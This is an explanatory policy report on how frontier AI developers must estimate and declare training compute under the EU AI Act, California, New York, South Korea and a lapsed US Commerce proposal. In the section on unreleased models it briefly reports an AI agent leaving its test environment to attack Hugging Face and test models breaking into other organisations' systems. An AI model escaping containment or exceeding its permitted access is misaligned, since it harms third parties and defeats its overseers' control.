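# Compute-use reporting by frontier AI developers: thresholds, deadlines and penalties

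## What is a compute declaration, and how is the figure worked out?

Compute-use reporting is regulation that requires AI developers to tell a public authority how much computation goes into training their models. The European Union already requires this, and some US states have written the same measure into their AI laws. A compute declaration is the filing in which a developer states how much compute it has used or plans to use, or that one of its models has crossed a set amount. It can be short. The core of the EU version is one number, plus a description of how the developer worked it out.

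Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or one multiplication. People frequently confuse it with FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, which chip makers use to quote speeds. Training totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros and is ten times 10^24.

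The models these laws cover consist of millions or, more often, billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, specialised chips, often thousands of them, repeatedly pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target and adjust the parameters slightly. This continues for weeks or months. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the computation usually happens in pre-training, on a very broad body of data. In post-training, the developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples or rewards it for good answers.

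A reporting threshold is the amount above which a developer must file. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity comes under closer scrutiny. The quantity could be revenue or number of users, but in AI law it has mostly been compute. The EU treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave that value as current in July 2026. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission. US state laws use the term "frontier developer" only for those who train with more than 10^26 FLOP.

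### Why regulators count operations

Regulators would like to know about the most capable models before release, but a model can't be tested before it exists. Its training compute can be estimated at the planning stage, because the developer has to book the chips. Bommasani and colleagues add that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and that data centre operators may be able to check the developer's figure. Compute also roughly tracks capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces data on 231 language models in which larger training runs are associated with better next-token prediction.

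Training compute is an imperfect proxy, though. Bommasani and colleagues point out that text and image models need very different amounts of compute, that better algorithms keep changing what a given amount can achieve, and that the figure doesn't show how many people will use the model or for what. Developers have also begun using more compute to let models work longer on each answer, which a training total leaves out. A little extra training can matter too. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a school mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should not stand alone and works best as a first filter that is easy to apply. Compute seems good enough for that limited purpose, but even if every developer filed perfectly,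 some capable models would never appear in the declarations.

### Two ways to reach the number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A developer may use any sound method, and the annex describes two.

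The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model. For most large language models it comes down to a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two occur in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass, when the training software works out how to adjust each parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's 10^25 threshold.

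A token counts each time it is used in training. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, entered in the annex as about 10 trillion tokens. Two other examples show that a threshold on parameters alone can rank models in the opposite order from their compute. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while a model six times its size trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22.

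The shortcut works only for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Sparse models use a small share of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full parameter count overstates the total, perhaps several times over. For sparse models, the developer has to use the general method and multiply the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass.

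The hardware-based method ignores the design of the model and looks at the machines:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that the run achieves on average. For example, a developer might train on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40%, the run takes 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about six times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 and a little under two-thirds of the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. The run adds about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so it passes the EU threshold on its fifteenth day.

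The number of chips and the duration come from the developer's own records and should be uncontroversial. Peak speed is easier to get wrong because it depends on the number format. Chips do arithmetic faster on less precise numbers, often about twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits. The European Commission asks developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the developer needs the peak speed for the format the run used and has to measure utilisation against that same peak.

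Utilisation is the least certain input. At 30% the 20,000-chip run comes to 4.7 × 10^25, and at 50% to 7.8 × 10^25. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%. Monitoring software often shows the share of time a chip is busy, which can be mistaken for utilisation, but a busy chip can still run far below its peak. A developer who entered 95% from such a dashboard would declare 1.5 × 10^26, which is above every threshold mentioned so far.

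The two methods should in principle give the same figure. A dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 26 trillion tokens, also comes to 6.2 × 10^25, so our 20,000 chips might produce a model of that sort. However, Erben and colleagues compared the methods in 23 cases and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Those estimates came from Epoch AI, a research organisation outside the companies, and a developer with its own logs ought to be more accurate. Part of the gap is systematic, because the hardware method tends to count everything the chips did, including work that the counting rules exclude.

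Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product) for the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within a factor of about 1.2 of each. They accept that this means more work for the developer. The Commission asks for only one estimate, by whatever method the developer chooses, and so gives up a fairly easy way of catching mistakes.

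### What goes into the total

Two careful developers with identical machines can declare different amounts of compute, mostly because they disagree about which operations to count. For the 10^25-operation threshold, the European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For models that do not reach systemic risk, it uses a narrower measure, counting only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters.

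The declared figure includes **post-training** compute, which varies a lot between models. Erben and colleagues put the supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 1% of its pre-training compute, and cite an estimate that post-training took roughly 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total compute budget. If the 20,000-chip run covers only pre-training, and post-training takes 20% of the final total, the declaration should show 7.8 × 10^25 instead of 6.2 × 10^25.

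Developers are most likely to differ in how they count compute for reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, the attempts are scored, and the parameters are then updated. A developer who counts only the updates can miss nearly all the compute. The extreme case in Erben and colleagues is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself. Producing one move for training took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from it took about 10^11, some 500 times less. Erben and colleagues would count the production of the moves because the moves were useful mainly to the model being trained. The Commission's general rule seems to lead to the same answer, although its annex does not discuss the case by name.

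Developers may also be unsure when to stop counting. The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to work done before deployment, but the European Commission treats all later development by the same developer as part of the same model, and tells developers to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP before releasing a model and another 1.5 × 10^24 on updates. The total reaches the threshold only if the updates count. The Commission's instruction favours counting them, but a developer who had read only the recital could reasonably stop at release.

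**Synthetic data** is training material generated by a model. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the compute used to generate all of it, including samples it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and all 100 count. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the generating model is as large as the one being trained and the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. The developer must count all 26, whereas counting only the samples kept would give eight.

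The total excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public data. A developer could therefore apparently lower its declared figure by publishing a dataset it had generated. Erben and colleagues would instead count generation only where the data depends on the current state of the model in training, which would exclude a private dataset that the developer could reuse for other models. Both rules are defensible, but they could produce very different declarations for a developer that relies heavily on generated data.

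**Discarded runs** mostly do not count towards the figure. The European Commission excludes compute whose only contribution was what staff learned from it, such as exploratory research or a failed data-generation experiment whose results the developer discarded. It also excludes tests of the finished model and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

The annex does not cover a main training run that fails and restarts from a saved copy of the model. A developer applying the general rule would subtract the lost work because it contributed nothing to the final model, while a developer working from the cluster's total hours would include it. In the running example, losing 10 days out of 90 would make a difference of 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11% of the total.

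The exclusion for repeated computation can make a larger difference. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them when needed, and developers need not count this repeated work. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token, rather than the six in the formula. If the 40% utilisation in the example includes that repeated work, the correct figure to declare is about 4.7 × 10^25.

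**Compute used to train other models** counts in some cases and not in others. When a developer merges several models by averaging their parameters, the compute behind all of them counts. Merging four models trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, though Erben and colleagues note that merging does not increase capabilities in proportion. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent", and the European Commission excludes the parent's own training compute. The figure for a small model distilled from the 6.2 × 10^25 model would include only its own training compute and the compute used to generate any unpublished text that the parent wrote for it. The Commission also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during post-training. Of all the exclusions,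 the one for distillation seems most likely to let a developer declare a small figure, or none, for a capable model, because the smaller model acquires much of what the parent learned but its figure omits the parent's training compute.

### When someone else modifies the model

If the original developer fine-tunes its own model, it adds the extra compute to that model's total. If a different company does the fine-tuning, the European Commission first considers whether the change is large enough to make that company the provider of a new model, with duties of its own. The indicative threshold is more than one third of the compute used for the original model, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the 20,000-chip model. Very few companies will reach it, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

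If the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the European Commission sets the bar at a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the 20,000-chip model is therefore far below the bar if it knows the original's figure, but above it if it neither knows the figure nor can estimate it. So whether the modifier has to file can depend on whether the original developer disclosed its figure.

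Relying on estimates can also lead to different results for the same modification. Two modifiers working from public information might estimate the original model's compute at 6.2 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the average gap between the two estimation methods. Their thresholds would then be 2.1 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification using 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed only the second.

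The Commission also counts the compute behind reused parameters towards a model's total. Combined with the one-third test, this appears to mean that a company that uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP becomes a provider and must count both amounts, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would then have to submit a systemic-risk notification, even though the original developer did not have to.

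### How exact the figure has to be

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer gives the figure to two significant digits, describes its method, and keeps a record of its assumptions. For the 20,000-chip run, a declared figure of 6.2 × 10^25 therefore covers values from about 4.3 × 10^25 to 8.1 × 10^25. That whole range is above the European threshold and below the American one, so the imprecision doesn't affect which threshold the run crosses.

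The 30% margin matters more close to a threshold. A developer whose best estimate is 8.5 × 10^24 may actually be at 1.1 × 10^25 and still have followed the instructions, which at that estimate are to keep monitoring and to notify if the total reaches the threshold. The margin is also narrower than the spread between methods that Erben and colleagues found. If one method gives an estimate 1.4 times the other's and the developer reports the lower one, the higher one falls outside the margin.

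The allowance covers uncertainty in measurement, but it is too small to cover differences in what developers count. Leaving out rejected samples or the attempts made in reinforcement learning can change a total by far more than 30%, so the description of the method is nearly as useful to a regulator as the number. A figure of 6.2 × 10^25 is hard to compare with other developers' figures if the declaration doesn't state whether it includes post-training.

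### Completeness and accuracy

Completeness is how much of the information developers must report reaches the regulator. It covers which developers file, when they file, and how many of the required items they answer. These three parts are called coverage, timeliness and content.

Suppose 20 developers owe a declaration. Sixteen file, 12 of them on time, and each filing answers 75% of the items. The regulator eventually receives 16/20 × 75%, or 60%, of what the developers owe, and it has 12/20 × 75%, or 45%, by the deadline. The four developers who never file account for 20 of the 40 percentage points that are never received, and blanks in the other 16 filings account for the other 20. A further 15 points arrive after the deadline.

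The same 60% could also arise if 12 developers filed on time and answered every item while eight filed nothing. More reminders about blank items would not help that regulator. A regulator usually can't calculate the 60% from its own records, because it may not know that 20 developers owe a filing. In the earlier example, it has 16 declarations, three-quarters of them on time and each three-quarters complete, but it can't tell from them that another four are missing.

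Counting items this way also treats them as equally important, which they rarely are. A filing that lacks a contact address gets the same content score as one that lacks the compute figure.

A declaration is accurate if its answers are correct, regardless of whether it is complete or on time. Suppose the 20,000-chip developer files on the first day and fills in every item, but takes its peak speed from the wrong line of the specification sheet and so declares 3.1 × 10^25, half the true amount. A competitor with an identical run files two weeks late and leaves the description of its method blank, but correctly declares 6.2 × 10^25. A regulator that scored filings by date and completeness would rate the first developer above the second.

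## What must AI developers file today, and are they filing it?

Among the AI laws now in force, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to give a regulator a figure for training compute. California, New York and South Korea use compute to decide which developers must produce other documents, such as a safety framework or a statement of ownership. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 that came much closer to requiring regular compute reports, but it never took effect. It is harder to tell whether developers are making the required filings, because they notify the European Commission confidentially and it has had the power to fine them only since August 2026.

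### The EU's notification and its technical file

Two duties in the AI Act produce a compute figure. The first is the systemic-risk notification. The second requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, and to give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) on request.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", the Act's legal test for systemic risk. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer to give notice without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. The 20,000-chip run described earlier passes 10^25 FLOP on day 15, so even a developer with no plan would have to file by day 29. A developer that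 booked the chips for 90 days would have known before the run started that it would pass the threshold, so its two weeks would start from when it knew.

Article 52 is less specific about what the notification must contain. It requires the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which, read literally, could mean only proof that the total is above 10^25. The expectation that developers will report an actual number comes mainly from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, so it has a weaker legal basis than the duty to notify. This probably matters little unless a developer wants to be uncooperative, because in practice it is difficult to prove that a model is over the threshold without working out a total.

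The developer can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

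Article 52 does not require developers to update the compute figure they report. If a developer notifies the Commission when its plan shows 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and then trains the model with five times that amount, it has met the deadline, but the Commission has an outdated number. The later total would be in the technical documentation.

Under Article 53 and Annex XI, that documentation covers the computational resources used in training (the annex gives the number of floating-point operations as an example), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The duty to compile it starts at around 10^23 FLOP, far below the systemic-risk threshold. A company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model should therefore have that figure on file, but it has to send it to the regulator only on request. Developers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold don't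 have to compile the file.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission obtain the file and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one each time. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete.

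Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find intent or negligence. Article 101 names incomplete information as an offence only in connection with Article 91 requests. An incomplete notification would have to be treated as a breach of Article 52, under the general offence of infringing the Act. If a developer files on time but leaves out its method, the Commission might therefore find it easier to formally request the missing part and penalise an incomplete answer than to penalise the original notification.

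Article 101 sets no fixed daily charge for delay. It mentions periodic penalty payments in a passage on setting amounts, but gives no rate for them. The Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted, so lateness can increase a fine but does not automatically trigger one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct developers to submit notifications, serious-incident reports and requests for reassessment through EU SEND, a secure filing platform. They also direct companies that signed the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice to submit their safety frameworks and model reports there. Companies that didn't sign are expected to report how they intend to comply instead.

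The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A missing document for one of those older models is therefore not yet a breach, which makes it harder to count the developers failing to file.

### Do the EU duties reach models that are not yet on the market?

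The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their developer places them on the market. Article 2 similarly excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. A developer could therefore argue that an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, so it can't be a systemic-risk model either, and nothing is due until launch. A consultation document published by Open Future (2025) lists the meaning of "placing on the market" among the concepts the Commission's guidelines were expected to clarify.

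The Commission reads the Act differently. In its general FAQ, it tells providers to notify it "when developing" a systemic-risk model. Its guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a trade news report. The best support for this reading is the Article 52 deadline, which can start running as soon as the developer knows its model will meet the condition. Recital 112 also supports it, because it relies on developers planning their compute in advance.

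The Commission's reading seems stronger for the notification. If nothing were due before launch, the words about a condition that will be met in future would apply only to the rare model that a developer releases below the threshold and then keeps training. It would be strange to write a two-week deadline around that case. The argument is weaker for the other systemic-risk duties, such as risk assessment, because Article 55 has no comparable wording about the future.

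It is also weaker for a model that the developer never intends to sell. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a product on sale, but makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it in-house and uses it to teach a much smaller model that it then releases. The counting rules exclude the parent's training compute from the smaller model's total. If the developer also persuades the Commission that the parent falls within the internal-use exception, its largest training run never appears in a declaration. More likely, the two would argue over whether the parent was "essential" to the product, which it plainly was in the ordinary sense of the word.

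Unreleased models can cause harm too. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. None of these incidents depended on a model being on sale. The EU's Court of Justice, which would have the final say, does not appear to have ruled on whether the rules cover unreleased models.

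### The American states use compute as an entry test

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. The law covers a developer as soon as it begins a training run above the 10^26 threshold. Compute from the same developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward that threshold. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

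Large frontier developers (revenue above $500 million) also publish a safety framework. They send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office. This summary is the closest thing to a periodic return in any AI law now in force, but neither it nor the transparency reports contain a compute figure. The state learns that a developer considers itself above 10^26 operations, but it can't tell whether the total was 1.1 × 10^26 or ten times as much.

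SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers failing to publish or send a required document, but it is worded to cover only large frontier developers. A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report, but the clause sets no penalty if it doesn't.

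New York's RAISE Act is now much like California's law. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original version placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the framework and transparency-report duties as identical to California's. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

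The main addition is registration. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. Developers also share the cost of running the scheme. The state opened an online portal for the statements in November 2026, and the deadline is 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

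Developers don't have to give a compute figure in the statement, but by filing it they effectively declare that they have crossed 10^26 operations. A company's absence from the register doesn't show that it stayed below that threshold, because it may instead have revenue under $500 million or have ignored the duty to file. Without the revenue condition, the department could infer more about compute from a company's absence.

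The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, puts New York's penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement has been reported. That figure is best treated as provisional, because The Paypers writes that the state may act against companies that fail to register but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has broad powers to make rules under the Act. The department might be able to use those powers to ask for more information later, including about compute, although the law doesn't currently require this.

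Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to California's, but it adds independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor with access to training records might notice that a developer has misjudged which of its models are above the threshold, but checking that is separate from checking whether the company follows its safety framework.

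### South Korea's small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its decree applies the safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute that also meet other criteria on how advanced and how risky they are. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks across the system's life, maintain a system for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Compute again helps determine whether the duties apply, but the Act does not list the compute total among the results developers must submit.

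Korea can impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, on a company that ignores a corrective order, fails to appoint a required domestic representative, or fails to tell users about certain uses of AI. A developer that doesn't submit its safety results can be fined only if the ministry orders it to comply and it disobeys. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

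### The quarterly return that never took effect

The US came closer than any other government to requiring regular reports on compute use. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government survey industry for national-security purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran an initial mandatory survey in early 2024. This survey is the closest thing AI policy has to a trial run of regular reporting, but unfortunately the bureau does not appear to have published any measure of how completely the companies answered.

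In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the collection permanent. A company would have to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within the next six months. It would also have to notify the bureau if it acquired or planned a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, connected by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. Reaching that peak would take about 100,000 chips, at 10^15 operations per second per chip. The 20,000-chip cluster in the running example would be well below it, and would need to train for about 145 days, instead of 90, to reach the training-run threshold.

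The company would have notified the bureau by a fixed date each quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them and seven calendar days to answer each request for clarification. The questions would have covered planned and current training, physical and cyber security, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and red-team test results.

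In each of the seven quarters after a notification, the company would have to report any changes or confirm that it had no relevant activity. No AI law in force requires this kind of confirmation, known as a nil return. Because the bureau would expect a reply every quarter, it could see when one was missing. But a company that had never filed would owe no nil return, and the bureau could still overlook it.

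The proposal was better designed for completeness than any of the state laws, but it did not automatically require companies to report their exact compute. The notification would have shown that a run exceeded 10^26, and the bureau would have learned the exact total only if it asked. The bureau expected no more than about 15 companies to be above its thresholds, few enough for officials to read every answer and follow up on any gaps.

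Companies that deliberately refused to report would have faced the Defense Production Act's penalties of a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine was trivial for a company that could afford such a cluster, but the threat of prison would presumably have mattered more to the executive responsible.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the bureau does not appear to have issued one since. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the information but left the Defense Production Act in place. A later administration could therefore try to require reporting again without a new statute, although companies might well challenge the use of the act for routine reporting.

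### The federal bill before Congress

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a national regime under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but it is still a bill and creates no duties yet. Representative Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists its referral that day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology and, as of September, no later action.

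The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws but adds a spending test. A "large frontier developer" would be one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one would need revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. The spending test would cover a heavily funded company with few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue test misses. A regulator deciding who should have filed would need a company's development accounts as well as its compute figures.

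Large frontier developers would need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The first would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after a developer qualified as large, whichever came later. The statement has no field for compute. Its contents resemble New York's: names, addresses, owners and three contacts. For a private company, the owners include everyone who held 5% or more in the previous five years. The developer would renew the statement every year, and sooner if the information changed materially or it transferred ownership of a frontier model.

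The bill's other filings don't require a compute figure either. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model, covering release date, languages, uses and risk assessments, and would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would add an annual independent audit and a quarterly summary of risks from internal use. A developer could comply fully without telling the government how many operations a model took, unless an official used a regulation on reporting formats or incidents to ask for that number.

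The bill sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating without a statement, giving false information in one or failing to pay the fee on time. Other breaches of the transparency section carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Thirty days without a registration would therefore cost $300,000, compared with up to $30 million for thirty days without a transparency report. Registration is in the same section, so a missing statement is also a breach of that section, but a court would probably apply the specific penalty. The larger penalty covers every frontier developer, including the smaller companies that California's clause leaves out.

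Unlike the EU's Article 101, the registration clause does not mention incomplete information. A company that left two owners out of its statement would still have filed one, and could say that nothing in it was false. The Under Secretary could address this by prescribing a form that the system rejects if any field is blank.

### What the compliance record shows so far

The European Commission's new powers to enforce the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. Sources differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq, a site that carries law-firm commentary, gives 29 August.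 The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29–30 August.

One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and the summary of training content that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish. Mondaq states that the second set alone went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary. But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Boursorama gives more than 30 for both sets together, which fits her account, so the number of companies asked for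 a missing summary is probably closer to 20 than 30.

Even 20 is notable a year after the duty began, because the summaries are public documents with an official template, and anyone can check whether a company has published one. The count may be too low, since the requests went only to companies that had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office, which leaves out any developer that had no summary but was talking to officials. It could also be too high, because some recipients may have only models released before August 2025, for which nothing is due until August 2027. Nobody has published how many companies owed a summary, so the share that complied can't be calculated.

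*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that an official found some smaller providers forthcoming and larger ones hesitant to share information, including through the summary. This is one official's impression from before the Commission could fine anyone, so the hesitancy may reflect negotiating tactics as much as capacity. Still, it counts against the assumption that incomplete filing is mainly a problem of small companies without lawyers.

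The requests reveal less about compute. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the general-purpose and systemic-risk criteria, and it asked systemic-risk providers extra questions about their duties under Article 55. A company can't check this without estimating its compute. However, no public account mentions a request about a late or missing systemic-risk notification. Everyone may have notified, or the Commission may not yet have found those who haven't. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies received requests, but not what each was asked.

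Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to confidentiality and trade secrets. No such list appears to be public, although the notification duty has applied since August 2025. Outside researchers could compare a published list with their own compute estimates and point out missing models. The register proposed in the FRONTIER Act would be less useful for this, since it would contain only developers that had already filed.

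The EU has announced no fines for missing or incomplete AI filings. Boursorama describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. No US state seems to have announced a penalty either. California's law was less than a year old in late 2026, and New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. This early, the lack of penalties is only weak evidence of whether developers are complying.

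The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the latest edition of a yearly scoring exercise by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, rated 13 companies on what they voluntarily disclose about their main models. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, as were training data and the effects of models after release.

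The index changed its questions and added companies between editions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. It also measures only public disclosure, and a company that keeps its compute secret from competitors can still give the AI Office an accurate figure in confidence, as many probably would. IBM's score does suggest that most of the gap is a matter of choice, because IBM has evidently found a way to collect the large amount of information it publishes.

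### The regimes side by side

Illinois is left out of the table below because its filings largely follow California's.

| Regime | Trigger | What the developer files | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum sanction | Compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Two weeks after it does, or after it is known that it will | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under the guidelines |
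| EU technical documentation (in force) | General-purpose model, indicated by 10^23 FLOP | Technical file, on request | Set in each request | AI Office | As above | Yes |
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations; some duties only above $500 million revenue | Transparency reports, incident reports, safety framework, risk summaries | At release; 15 days for incidents; every three months for summaries | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers | No |
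| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Similar documents, plus a disclosure statement | Statement before operating; 72 hours for incidents | Public; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million; reported $1,000 a day for no statement | No |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force, fines deferred) | 10^26 FLOP plus other criteria | Results of safety measures | Set by the ministry's rules | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, after a corrective order | No |
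| US Commerce proposal (2024, never final) | Run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | Notification of current and planned activity, then answers to questions | Quarterly; 30 days for answers; 7 for follow-ups | Bureau of Industry and Security | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Only if the questions asked for it |
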